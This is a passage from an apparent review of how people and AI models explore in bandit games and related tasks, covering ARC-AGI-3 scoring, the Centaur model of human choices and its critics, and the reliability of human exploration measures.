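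The fitted models were much easier to tell apart when they played the task themselves than when they predicted people's clicks. On the generated grids, simulated players that learned about each tile separately earned little more than random clicking would, while those that generalised across tiles earned about as much as people. A model can predict many of a person's clicks just by staying close to the previous one, but it cannot find the good tiles that way.

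The uncertainty bonus was about 0.5 in all three experiments, and the fitting procedure recovered known values from simulated players. Directed exploration is therefore easier to detect here than in the four-armed drifting game, where habit obscured it. The estimates still depend on the version of the game and the age of the players. In *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, the same people searched a grid of locations and a set of striped patterns, where similar patterns gave similar rewards. The Gaussian process predicted both searches best, but the balance between directed and random exploration differed. Children in an earlier version generalised less than adults and sought out unknown tiles more eagerly, and *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* extends the comparison to 281 people aged 5 to 55.

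Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2021), in *Gamifying optimization*, applied a more lenient test to people searching a continuous space. A choice fails only if another location had both a higher estimated payoff and more uncertainty, making it better for both exploiting and exploring. A sizeable number of choices still failed. The Gaussian process is a good summary of how people search, but individual choices can differ greatly from it.

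### Language models as a source of candidates

Similarity between tiles on a board depends on distance, while similarity between film titles or research ideas depends on meaning, which language models learn a great deal about from text. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, measured how much this helps by testing separately how well models nominate a few options out of many and how well they pick the best option from data.

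For the first job, a model picked 10 or 19 films out of 1,682. The UCB algorithm then played 1,000 rounds with those films as its arms, and the payoffs came from one viewer's ratings, out of 943 viewers.

| Who nominated the films | Reward with 10 films | Reward with 19 films |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| Random choice | 570 | 600 |
| One random film per genre | – | 617 |

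Both are small open models, and both did clearly better than chance. In a second task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and proposed titles, which scored higher the closer their meaning was to the real title. For papers in theoretical high-energy physics, a single proposal scored 0.65 on average and a set of five scored 0.73, so most of the benefit came from the first guess. A program that picked five suitable titles from other papers scored 0.40, but it is a weak baseline because it could not write its own titles.

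The models did worse at the second job. With five ordinary arms, GPT-5 mini always identified the one with the best average so far. But when the best arm depended on the situation, the models did worse than linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to the data. This was true even in a text-based task whose payoffs did not follow straight lines, where regression picked the right action only 70 percent of the time and every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o scored lower.

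This seems to contradict the results of the button game, in which reasoning models lost more by collecting poor evidence than by misreading it. But "exploration" refers to a different skill in each experiment. Choosing buttons well requires responding to each result, whereas nominating films requires no feedback and depends on what a model learned in training. Harris and Slivkins had no human participants, so it is unclear whether a keen filmgoer would nominate better films than Mistral-7B.

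### Combining elements

Prior knowledge matters just as much in a game with human data. In the video game *Little Alchemy 2*, a player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements in pairs to make new ones, such as steam. There are 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, of which 3,452 (1.3 percent) produce anything. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) compared four language models with the records of 29,493 people.

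People discovered 42 elements on average within 500 attempts. The smaller Llama 3.1 model discovered 9, the larger one 25, GPT-4o 35, and o1, an early reasoning model, 177.

These averages don't account for the number of attempts. Each model made 500, while people stopped when they liked and made 159 on average. Over their whole games, people averaged 51 elements, or roughly one for every three attempts. GPT-4o needed about fourteen attempts per element, so it was much further behind people than the averages of 35 and 42 suggest. o1 needed just under three, so it was about as efficient as people, not four times better. But it kept up that rate for three times as many attempts, which is impressive because successes become rarer as the collection grows.

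Pan and colleagues explain the scores by two drives. The first is uncertainty, a preference for elements the player has seldom used:

U(e) = √(ln T / (n(e) + 1)),

where T is the number of attempts so far and n(e) is how many of them involved element e. After 100 attempts, an unused element has a value of 2.15 and one used 24 times has 0.43. This is nearly the same as the bonus in UCB.

The second drive, empowerment, is a preference for combinations that open up further combinations. It has no counterpart in an ordinary bandit, where pulling an arm never creates new arms. For a pair of elements A and B,

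empowerment(A, B) = P(the pair works) × Σ P(the result is i) × empowerment(i), summed over all elements i.

In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. If those counts are the empowerment values, an attempt with an even chance of making "human" is worth 0.5 × 83 = 41.5, and one certain to make "alien" is worth 1. The actual values came from a neural network from earlier research, and Pan and colleagues then raised or lowered them as a player's attempts succeeded or failed.

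A regression measured how strongly uncertainty and empowerment predicted the elements that a player chose. Both predicted people's choices. The weight on empowerment was near zero for GPT-4o and the two Llama models, and higher for o1 than for people. Making the models' word choices more random increased the weight on uncertainty but did not change the weight on empowerment.

The regression cannot distinguish foresight from memory. Recipe lists for the game are easy to find online, and a model that remembers from training that some pair makes "human" would look strongly driven by empowerment. Testing models on invented elements and recipes would separate the two.

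The "too fast" in the title refers to an analysis of the larger Llama model's internal activity. Activity in layer 2 best tracked uncertainty and activity in layer 1 best predicted the choice, whereas empowerment showed up most clearly in layer 72. Pan and colleagues infer that the model decides before it has processed empowerment. But a model's answer comes out of its last layer, so information in layer 72 can still affect the answer. Their own test suggests that it does, because switching off the unit most closely tied to empowerment further reduced the model's small reliance on empowerment.

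### Working out hidden rules

The button game fixed the number of presses. In Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, by contrast, part of the difficulty was knowing when to stop. Their three environments have rules that a player must discover by experiment and then write down:

- a 10-by-10 grid on which five letters have hidden effects on score and energy
- a machine that changes pairs of five-letter sequences by five hidden rules
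- a laboratory for breeding an alien organism with three sets of genes

Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the written rules. People scored higher than all five models in the experiment, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

In one condition, the models had to take a fixed number of steps, 50 in the first two environments and 25 in the third. In the other, they could stop whenever they liked. On the letter sequences, all five models made only a quarter to a third as many tool calls when they could choose when to stop. Qwen3, which had made the most calls in the fixed condition, lost 6.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in each of the other two environments, so the freedom to stop helped a model that used it well. The researchers attribute many failures to "in-context locking", in which a model settles on an early pattern and stops questioning it. This resembles the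 suffix failures in win-or-lose bandits, except that the model gets stuck on a hypothesis instead of an arm.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the human action count

ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. Players know which actions are available but must try them to learn what they do and what counts as winning. The games have no payoffs, but every action, including exploratory ones, counts against the player.

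ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the controlled study that produced the human data. In it, 458 members of the public played in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco, and nobody saw the same game twice. They received about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains how the human results enter a machine's score. For each level that the machine completes,

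level score = (human actions / machine actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

The human figure is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. A machine scores 0.25 if it takes twice as many actions and 0.01 if it takes ten times as many. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, with unfinished levels counted as zero.

Suppose a game has five levels and the human figure is 20 actions for each. A machine completes the first two levels in 20 actions each and the next two in 40 each, and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 32 percent, although it completed four of the five levels. The squaring makes very low scores ambiguous. When ARC Prize released the test, every frontier model scored below 1 percent, which could mean that a model completed no levels or that it completed some with far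 too many actions.

ARC Prize calls the games 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people beat each game. But only 145 of the 342 plays in the published records of the 25 public games, or 42 percent, ended in a complete win. In the game ft09, four of the ten players finished all six levels and two finished none. Under the rules that apply to machines, the ten would have averaged 46 percent if each had matched the median number of actions on every level they completed.

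momom2, a pseudonymous forum commenter, called the contrast between people and models "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce it. In this view, the metric guarantees high human scores and conceals superhuman play. The objection is partly right. The human figure leaves out everybody who got stuck, and the cap limits the credit for beating it. But models scoring below 1 percent were also far behind the ordinary players in ft09, so the gap in March was real.

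The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the human figure was originally the second-best of ten first-time players. In April, soon after the release, ARC Prize replaced this with the median and raised the cap from 1 to 1.15. Together, the changes added about half a percentage point to scores, so they explain almost none of what followed.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in early July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 percent two weeks later, and GPT-6 at 99.95 percent at the start of September. Its November entries are Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent and GPT-6.2 at 100 percent.

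The list makes progress look even faster than it was, because it mixes results from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two of them. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter.

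GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in a harness that discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI disputed that set-up and, according to The Decoder, claimed that the model scored higher than Claude Opus 5 when it kept its reasoning.

Even without the Provider Adapter, progress was steep. Less than two months separated GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent from GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 percent.

For GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning mattered more than reasoning at length. It scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, "none", but only 62.7 percent with the Standard harness at the highest.

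Astra also needed less experience than people. With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it took fewer actions than the human figure on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. A frontier model that has understood how a game works generally completes it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

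### How far a ranking carries, and for how long

Small bandits were a poor guide to these larger tasks. Reasoning did not reliably lower regret in the ten-round game with two arms, but in the element game the one reasoning model found five times as many elements as GPT-4o. Ten rounds with two arms leave little room for reasoning to help. The element game has a quarter of a million possible pairs, so trying them without a plan works poorly.

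Success on a large task does not carry over to noisy choices either. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but in the noisy simulated laboratory of Karim and Keon it still used somewhat too many measurements on known candidates. Actions in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules, so a few tries can show what each one does. A slot machine that has paid once may still be the worse one, and deciding how many more times to pull it is a different skill. None of these larger tasks both tests the two skills and has human results for comparison.

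Rankings of people against models in these tasks do not last. In a 2018 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Björn Meder, one of the researchers behind the tile experiments, said that "in most areas human intelligence is still far superior to machine intelligence". That was a fair judgement for years. In the element game, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o did worse than people, but the December 2024 version of o1 did better. On ARC-AGI-3, model scores rose from below 1 percent to near 100 in less than six months. In *UltraHorizon*, people outperformed five models released in 2025 or earlier, all of which are now well behind the best.

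A claim that people explore better than machines therefore needs to include the date, the model's name and a description of the harness. The human records stay useful for longer, because researchers can score each new model against the same 29,493 game histories or the same 342 plays. But the human standard can change even when the human play stays the same. Within weeks of releasing its test, ARC Prize changed its standard from the second-best player to the median.

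## Simulated participants: the Centaur model

Stored human records cover only games that people have already played, so for a new game a researcher has to recruit new players or find a program that plays as people would. The best-known attempt at such a program is Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) presents the model as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts people's choices well, but they dispute why it does so and whether it can also play like a person.

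### Ten million choices as training text

The training data, a collection named Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices. Some of the experiments are bandit tasks, including the Horizon Task, and others test memory, planning, category learning and choices between gambles. The team rewrote each participant's session as one text, with the instructions first and then every trial in order. In one bandit session, a player choosing between slot machines B and C presses C and gets −8 points, then presses B twice and gets 0 points and then 1 point.

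Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The team left these parameters alone and trained small extra matrices beside them. Where a layer of the original model multiplies its input X by a large matrix W, the same layer in Centaur computes

output = X × W + α × X × L₁ × L₂.

Here α is a fixed scaling factor, L₁ has 8 columns and L₂ has 8 rows. If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it holds 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together hold 128,000. Across the whole model, the added numbers come to 0.15 percent of the original size. Training adjusted only these added numbers, and only to make the participants' responses more probable, with the instructions and payoffs as context. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. The team also made a smaller version, Minitaur, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

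### How the predictions are scored

Before each choice, Centaur reads the session so far, including what the person really chose and won, and gives a probability to every possible response. The score is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(the choice the person made), with the sum over all N choices.

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 to the three presses in the session above. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.51, and their average, 0.48, is the model's score. Lower scores are better, and guessing scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three. Confident errors raise the score sharply. If the model had given the last press a probability of 0.05, it would have scored 1.30, much worse than guessing.

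The typical probability the model assigned to a person's actual choice is exp(−NLL), the same measure that earlier sections used for other models. An NLL of 0.48 corresponds to 62 percent.

### Ahead of the specialist models

The team trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. One was a version of the two-step task, a planning game, with a story about magic carpets instead of the spaceship story used in Psych-101. Another was Maggie's Farm, which adds a third arm to the Horizon Task. The table gives the NLL, with the typical probability in brackets.

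| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Maggie's Farm | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

Centaur beat the task-specific models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also helped to predict how long people took to respond. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is more open. In a statistical model that also allowed for differences between people or experiments, the spread of Centaur's probabilities accounted for 58 percent of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 38 percent for the task-specific models. Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the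 work, called it "pretty impressive" in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, a New York Times article.

The comparison favours Centaur, as Namazova, Musslick and colleagues explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Researchers usually fit a choice model to each participant separately, but the Centaur team fitted one set of parameter values to everybody in the training data. The specialist model therefore had to treat each new person as average, whereas Centaur could use the earlier part of a session to adjust to a cautious or erratic player.

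The specialist model was at an even larger disadvantage on Maggie's Farm, where it used parameter values from the Horizon Task without refitting and did barely better than guessing among three arms. Its 38 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well a choice model built for Maggie's Farm would do. The untrained Llama is a fairer comparison, and Centaur's improvement on it, from 54 to 66 percent, is substantial.

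### Predicting a player and replacing one

A model can get a good NLL without playing like a human, because it predicts each choice from the person's real history, which keeps its errors from accumulating. Suppose the better arm changes halfway through a 100-trial game, and a person switches arms once, soon after the change. A rule that repeats the last choice with probability 0.9 gives 90 percent to 98 of the person's choices and 10 percent to the one switch. The typical probability it gives the person's choices is 88 percent, which is an excellent score. When the same rule plays alone, it ignores payoffs, switches about ten times at random moments, and picks the better arm half the time on average.

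A simulated participant has to generate humanlike behavior, not just predict people's choices. Binz and colleagues tested this ability in three experiments by feeding Centaur's own choices back to it. In the Horizon Task, Centaur earned about as much as people and showed a similar level of directed exploration. In the two-step task, its runs covered the range of strategies that people use. In the third experiment, which used economic games, it correctly predicted people's moves 64 percent of the time and an artificial player's moves 35 percent of the time, and people show the same imbalance.

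Namazova and colleagues examined Centaur's play at greater length and found worse results. Their first game had two arms that paid out 80 and 20 percent of the time, and these probabilities swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted human choices better than Llama 3.1 70B, but when it played alone, its response to the swap was weaker. In some of its 32 runs, it stayed with the original arm to the end. In others, it chose that arm 40 to 60 percent of the time, as if the payoffs made no difference. Llama's play was closer to the target.

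However, the target in that game was a simulated learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 2.5, so the experiment cannot measure how far Centaur's behavior was from people's. Still, staying with an arm for 50 trials after it stops giving rewards is hard to justify by any reasonable standard.

The Horizon Task run did use human data, from the 31 people in the 2014 experiment. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a simple learning model did. When Centaur played the task itself, the horizon did not affect its choices the way it affects people's, and its share of best choices did not rise during the long games as people's does.

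This result and the team's own Horizon Task runs can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Binz and colleagues compared the size of the information bonus, while the critics compared short games with long ones. A constant preference for the less-known machine is enough to produce a bonus, so comparing the two game lengths is the better test of exploration.

### Why the score hides the horizon effect

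Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, found the same weakness in Minitaur when it predicted people's choices instead of playing alone. Hou gave eight models the real histories of six people in the Horizon Task and examined the first free choice in games where one machine was less known. The people chose that machine 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. In the models' predictions, this difference ranged from −0.5 to 2.6 points.

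Six people is a small sample, and the rise among the 82 students in an earlier study was only about 3 points. But the models were given the same six people's games, and the shortfall for each of the eight models was too large to be explained by chance.

Minitaur nevertheless had an NLL of 0.409 on these people's free choices, close to the 0.400 of a learning model that Hou fitted to other participants. A model can miss the effect that the Horizon Task was designed to measure with almost no increase in its NLL, because only one free choice in seven is the first choice of a game with unequal information. If people took the less-known machine 45 percent of the time in short games and 55 percent in long ones, and a model predicted 50 percent in both, the error would add 0.005 to the NLL of each such choice and less than 0.001 to the average over all free choices. The simple learning model that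 Namazova and colleagues used has no term for the horizon.

### One arm, 800 times

Minitaur failed more visibly in Hou's drifting game, where the better of the two arms changes from time to time. It chose the arm labelled F on all 800 trials and was therefore right 49 percent of the time.

Minitaur's probability for F varied between 0.56 and 0.93. Random draws from those probabilities would have picked the other arm at least 50 times, so the choices must have come from a rule that always takes the more probable arm. This rule makes Minitaur look more rigid than its probabilities are. The choice of rule also affected results in the Horizon Task, where Minitaur picked the better machine 71 percent of the time when Hou drew its choices at random from its probabilities, and 84 percent when Hou always took the more probable one. But the choice of rule doesn't explain why F remained the more probable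 arm after every reversal.

Other small models in the test did adapt. Intern-Decision, a 4-billion-parameter model trained for quick decisions and not on human choices, chose the new best arm 42 percent of the time just after a reversal and 91 percent about fifteen trials later. The text that Hou supplied was therefore enough for a model to follow the payoffs.

Minitaur is smaller than Centaur, and its developers warn that it generalises less robustly, so the result is not a substitute for testing Centaur itself. The result still matters in practice, because Minitaur runs on free hardware and is the version a researcher with a small budget would use.

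### Earlier choices as a shortcut

People tend to repeat their earlier choices, and a model can use this to predict them without using any information about the experiment. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested the effects of task information and earlier choices separately. Centaur outperformed the specialist models even when the prompt contained only a person's earlier choices and no task information. In other experiments, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed.

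Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts of the four experiments on which Centaur had done best, one of them a bandit in which neighbouring arms pay similar amounts. They tried three versions:

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four.
- With a false instruction to answer J every time, it again beat them on all four.
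- With nothing left but the choices, it beat them on two of the four.

In every experiment, Centaur made better predictions with the original prompt than with any altered version, so the missing text did matter. Liu and Ding nonetheless conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not understand the instructions.

The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The transcript that followed it showed a person who was plainly not pressing J every time, so a model meant to predict that person should ignore the instruction. When the instructions were removed, the transcript still described every trial, and much of the task can be guessed from those descriptions. The experiment does reveal a problem with using Centaur to simulate participants. Real people do what a new instruction asks, but if a psychologist changed the wording to see how behaviour changes,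 Centaur could reproduce the old behaviour.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, made the test broader. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments. They measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (guessing NLL − NLL with the altered prompt) / (guessing NLL − NLL with the full prompt).

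If guessing scores 0.69, the full prompt 0.45 and the altered prompt 0.49, retention is 0.20 / 0.24, or about 0.83. Averaged over eight of the models, the results were:

| Prompt | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Also no details of stimuli and payoffs ("some points" for a number) | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced Centaur's accuracy only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. But with only the choice history, its predictions were worse than guessing on average, so relying on past choices cannot explain most of its accuracy. Xie and Zhu's result held in the two of their experiments that Oh and Gobet also tested, though it does not seem to be typical.

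A model that only lacked information, and allowed for this in its probabilities, would do no worse than guessing, so its retention would not fall below zero. The models with retention below zero were confidently wrong, probably because they had never seen prompts like these in training. The table therefore exaggerates how much the payoffs and stimuli contribute to a normal prediction.

### The team's newer evidence

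Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* covered Liu and Ding's study. The Centaur team had not responded to the reporter's request for comment by publication. Ding told the reporter that the study was not meant to deny Centaur's value. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute thought that the study, which covered four tasks, could not refute the wider programme but had shifted the burden of proof.

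The team has since produced evidence on the charge of overfitting, meaning that Centaur learned the quirks of its training data. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. On experiments that were not in its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The gain is small, but a model that had only memorised quirks would not show it. Because it is a gain in prediction, it does not answer the objection about play.

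In the same article, the extra training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot made the model worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, and the gap has grown with newer generations of Qwen models. This further supports training on human choices. An ordinary chatbot is therefore a poor substitute for Centaur as a simulated participant.

Model size also affects how well the gains carry over to new tasks. On familiar experiments, Oh and Gobet matched a 70-billion-parameter Centaur with a 0.6-billion-parameter model by giving it larger added matrices, and all fourteen of their models beat the best untrained one. On 18 new experiments, only three of the fourteen did. They conclude that such models can be trusted for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 but have not been validated for other kinds.

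### Superhuman memory and the lack of a theory

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value Psych-101 as a resource but reject the larger claims. They argue that Centaur's developers never severely tested it on the effects that matter to psychological theory, that the model lacks basic human limits, and that it would explain nothing even if its behaviour were right.

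Bowers's tests illustrate the second objection. In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science*, Cathleen O'Grady (2025) reported that Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in these tests, while people commonly recall about seven. With suitable prompting, it also gave response times of 1 millisecond.

The digit test is relevant to bandits because people forget payoffs during a long game. Centaur has the whole session in its prompt and has to infer from human choices how much people forget. It may manage this for familiar games. In a memory task from Hou's collection, people did about 13 points worse when they had to keep track of six items instead of two, and Minitaur's accuracy fell by a similar amount. But Minitaur got only 49 percent right overall, where guessing gives 33 percent, so it reproduced the effect of memory load but was far less accurate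 than people. Either model would be a poor choice for simulating people in a new bandit task that strains memory in an unfamiliar way. The response times matter less here, since there is little reason to use a text model to predict them.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching outputs cannot distinguish a cognitive system from one that isn't. Both points are fair, but they concern whether Centaur explains the mind, which it need not do to serve as a simulated participant. Namazova and colleagues compare it with AlphaFold, which is useful because it predicts the shapes of proteins correctly, even though it doesn't model how they fold. The problem with using Centaur as a stand-in for human participants is that it sometimes doesn't play as they do.

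### Imitating one person

A human baseline also includes the differences between people, but a model can learn little about these from Psych-101, which never follows the same person from one experiment to another. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) recruited 601 people, each of whom did six of twelve tasks. Three of the twelve were bandits: a two-armed game, a four-armed game with drifting payoffs and a row of thirty related arms. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, first on Psych-101 and then on the new data. The resulting model, also called Cross-Centaur, predicts what a person does in one task from what the same person did in another.

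Given only a description of a bandit game, the model assigned the person's actual choice a typical probability of 44.5 percent. Adding a stranger's behaviour in another task raised this to 45.0 percent, while adding the person's own raised it to 46.1 percent. The person's own record therefore improved prediction by about one percentage point more than a stranger's. It helped more for choices between gambles or between sooner and later payments, raising the figure from 41.1 to 45.4 percent.

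When Asano and colleagues kept the drifting game out of the new training data entirely, Cross-Centaur hardly differed from the version trained only on Psych-101 (an NLL of 0.808 against 0.815). Its predicted regrets in the two-armed game also varied less than people's did. In the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, a simpler approach, giving the model a participant's age, gender, education and questionnaire results, barely improved individual predictions. A simulated group may therefore have about the right average but too few unusual players. The human range of regret estimated from such a group would then be too narrow for judging whether a machine falls within it.

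### Can a simulated baseline replace people?

Centaur is not yet a suitable substitute for human participants in judging other machines. It is most reliable on the experiments in Psych-101, for which human data already exist and are mostly public. It would be most useful for new games, but its accuracy is least certain there. A benchmark also requires a participant that can play the game, and Centaur's ability to do this has the weakest evidence.

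Centaur is also a language model, so it may share the weaknesses of the models it would help to judge. Suppose a chatbot chooses the less-known machine 2 percentage points more often in long games than in short ones. On a scale like CogBench's, where the average person counts as 1, the chatbot would score 0.2 against Hou's six participants, whose rate rose by 10 points. Against a simulated player whose rate rose by only 2.6 points, the largest change among Hou's eight models, it would score about 0.8 and seem nearly human, and nothing in the simulated data would reveal the error.

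Replacing human participants with Centaur would also save too little money to justify the risk of measuring a machine against the wrong standard. Asano and colleagues spent about 903,000 yen on their data, or roughly 1,500 yen per participant for a median of 36 minutes.

One better use of Centaur is to estimate how predictable people are in a familiar game. A choice model that does much worse than Centaur is probably missing a pattern. Binz and colleagues used it this way on an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. They compared models by a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. A strategy that another language model had proposed scored 181.7, and Centaur scored 72.5. The team looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the strategy had not, then changed the strategy from a strict rule to a weighted average.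 The resulting formula, which a person can read, scored 71.7.

Researchers can also use Centaur to try out a design before recruiting people. If it almost never finds the best arm in a proposed bandit game, the payoffs may be too close together, which a small pilot with people can check. They could also run Centaur alongside a human sample and report both, treating the simulated results as one more set of machine results to compare with the human ones.

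## How stable human exploration measures are

A human baseline can be unsound even when it comes from real people, because the measure itself may be poor. Psychologists check a measure's test-retest reliability, which is how consistently people who score high in one session score high again in a later one. They also check its convergent validity, which is how closely different tasks meant to measure the same trait agree in how they rank people. An unreliable exploration score is mostly noise, and one without convergent validity describes how a person plays one game but is weak evidence of how they explore in general.

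### A clear group effect with unreliable scores

Suppose five people play two games that measure directed exploration, then play both again six weeks later. The score is how many percentage points more often a person chooses the less-known arm when the horizon is longer.

| Person | Game 1, first session | Game 1, second session | Game 2, first session | Game 2, second session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
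| A | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| D | 9 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 18 | 18 |

The average score is 10 in every column. In game 1 everyone scores close to 10, so the first-session average is 14 standard errors above zero and the effect is easy to detect. But person A drops from the highest score to the second lowest, and the correlation between sessions is only 0.1. In game 2 people's scores differ much more, so the average is only 3.5 standard errors above zero, but the correlation between sessions is 0.99.

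Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain this pattern with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, a common measure of reliability:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions).

Differences between people raise the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of retest reliability, but make a group effect harder to detect. Experimenters have refined their tasks to produce effects that nearly everyone shows, which makes those tasks poor at telling people apart. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The effect is easy to demonstrate in a small sample, but its retest reliability is often low. Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.5 poor, one from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate and anything higher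 good.

### The same people in three bandit games

Witte and colleagues tested their three standard games for both properties. Of the 357 people who did the first session, 236 passed the checks, which included playing better than chance. Six weeks later, 175 of them completed a usable second session. Each session also included three working memory tasks and five questionnaires.

The switch rate, the share of pulls on which a player changes arms, was the simplest measure and the most stable, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) between 0.56 and 0.69 in the three games. The fitted parameters were less stable. In both the two-armed and the drifting game, the ICC was 0.51 for the weight on uncertainty, which measures directed exploration, and 0.47 for the weight on estimated payoffs. In the Horizon Task, where each score is the change from short to long games, the ICC was 0.30 for uncertainty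 and 0.11 for payoffs.

The Horizon Task figures are low partly because a change score contains the noise of two measurements. If the 80 games are split evenly among the four combinations of length and information, each directed exploration score compares 20 long games with 20 short ones. If someone picks the less-known machine half the time in both, chance alone gives this score a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. The average score among the 82 students tested by Sadeghiyeh and colleagues was about 3 points.

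One group effect also changed between sessions. In the first session, people's choices followed the payoffs less strictly in long games than in short ones, the usual sign of random exploration. In the second, the same people followed the payoffs equally strictly in both. This version of the task was fairly short and hid earlier payoffs, so the result doesn't overturn the larger pooled data, but a human average from one session may not hold even for the same people in a later one.

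Switch rates correlated at 0.36 to 0.49 across games, about as well as the three working memory tasks correlated with one another. Uncertainty weights correlated at 0.39 between the two-armed and drifting games, but only at 0.12 and 0.17 between the Horizon Task and each of the other two. Payoff weights barely correlated, and one pair had a correlation of −0.17.

Unreliable scores hold such correlations down. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, give the standard formula:

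observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Even if the Horizon Task and the drifting game measured exactly the same trait, their uncertainty weights could correlate at only about √(0.30 × 0.51) = 0.39. For the two-armed and drifting games, the maximum is 0.51, so the observed correlation of 0.39 would correspond to a true correlation of roughly 0.76. The Horizon Task is the outlier, which matters because researchers use it most to test machines for directed exploration.

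### What better modelling recovered

Witte and colleagues then dropped the term for total uncertainty from the two-armed model and scored the Horizon Task using only its long games. They also used factor analysis, which estimates what a person's scores in several tasks have in common and sets aside what is specific to each task.

| Parameter | ICC, original model | ICC, simplified model |
|---|---|---|
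| Horizon Task, payoffs | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Horizon Task, uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Two-armed game, payoffs | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Two-armed game, uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The first two changes did not improve reliability on average, but the factor analysis helped. All three games contributed about equally to the common factor for payoffs, which correlated at 0.78 between sessions. How strictly a person follows payoffs in bandit games is therefore a stable trait, if one measures it with several games.

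The common factor for uncertainty emerged only in the second session. The drifting game dominated it, with a loading of 0.89 in the first-session data, against 0.14 for the Horizon Task. (A loading is roughly the correlation between a score and the common factor.)

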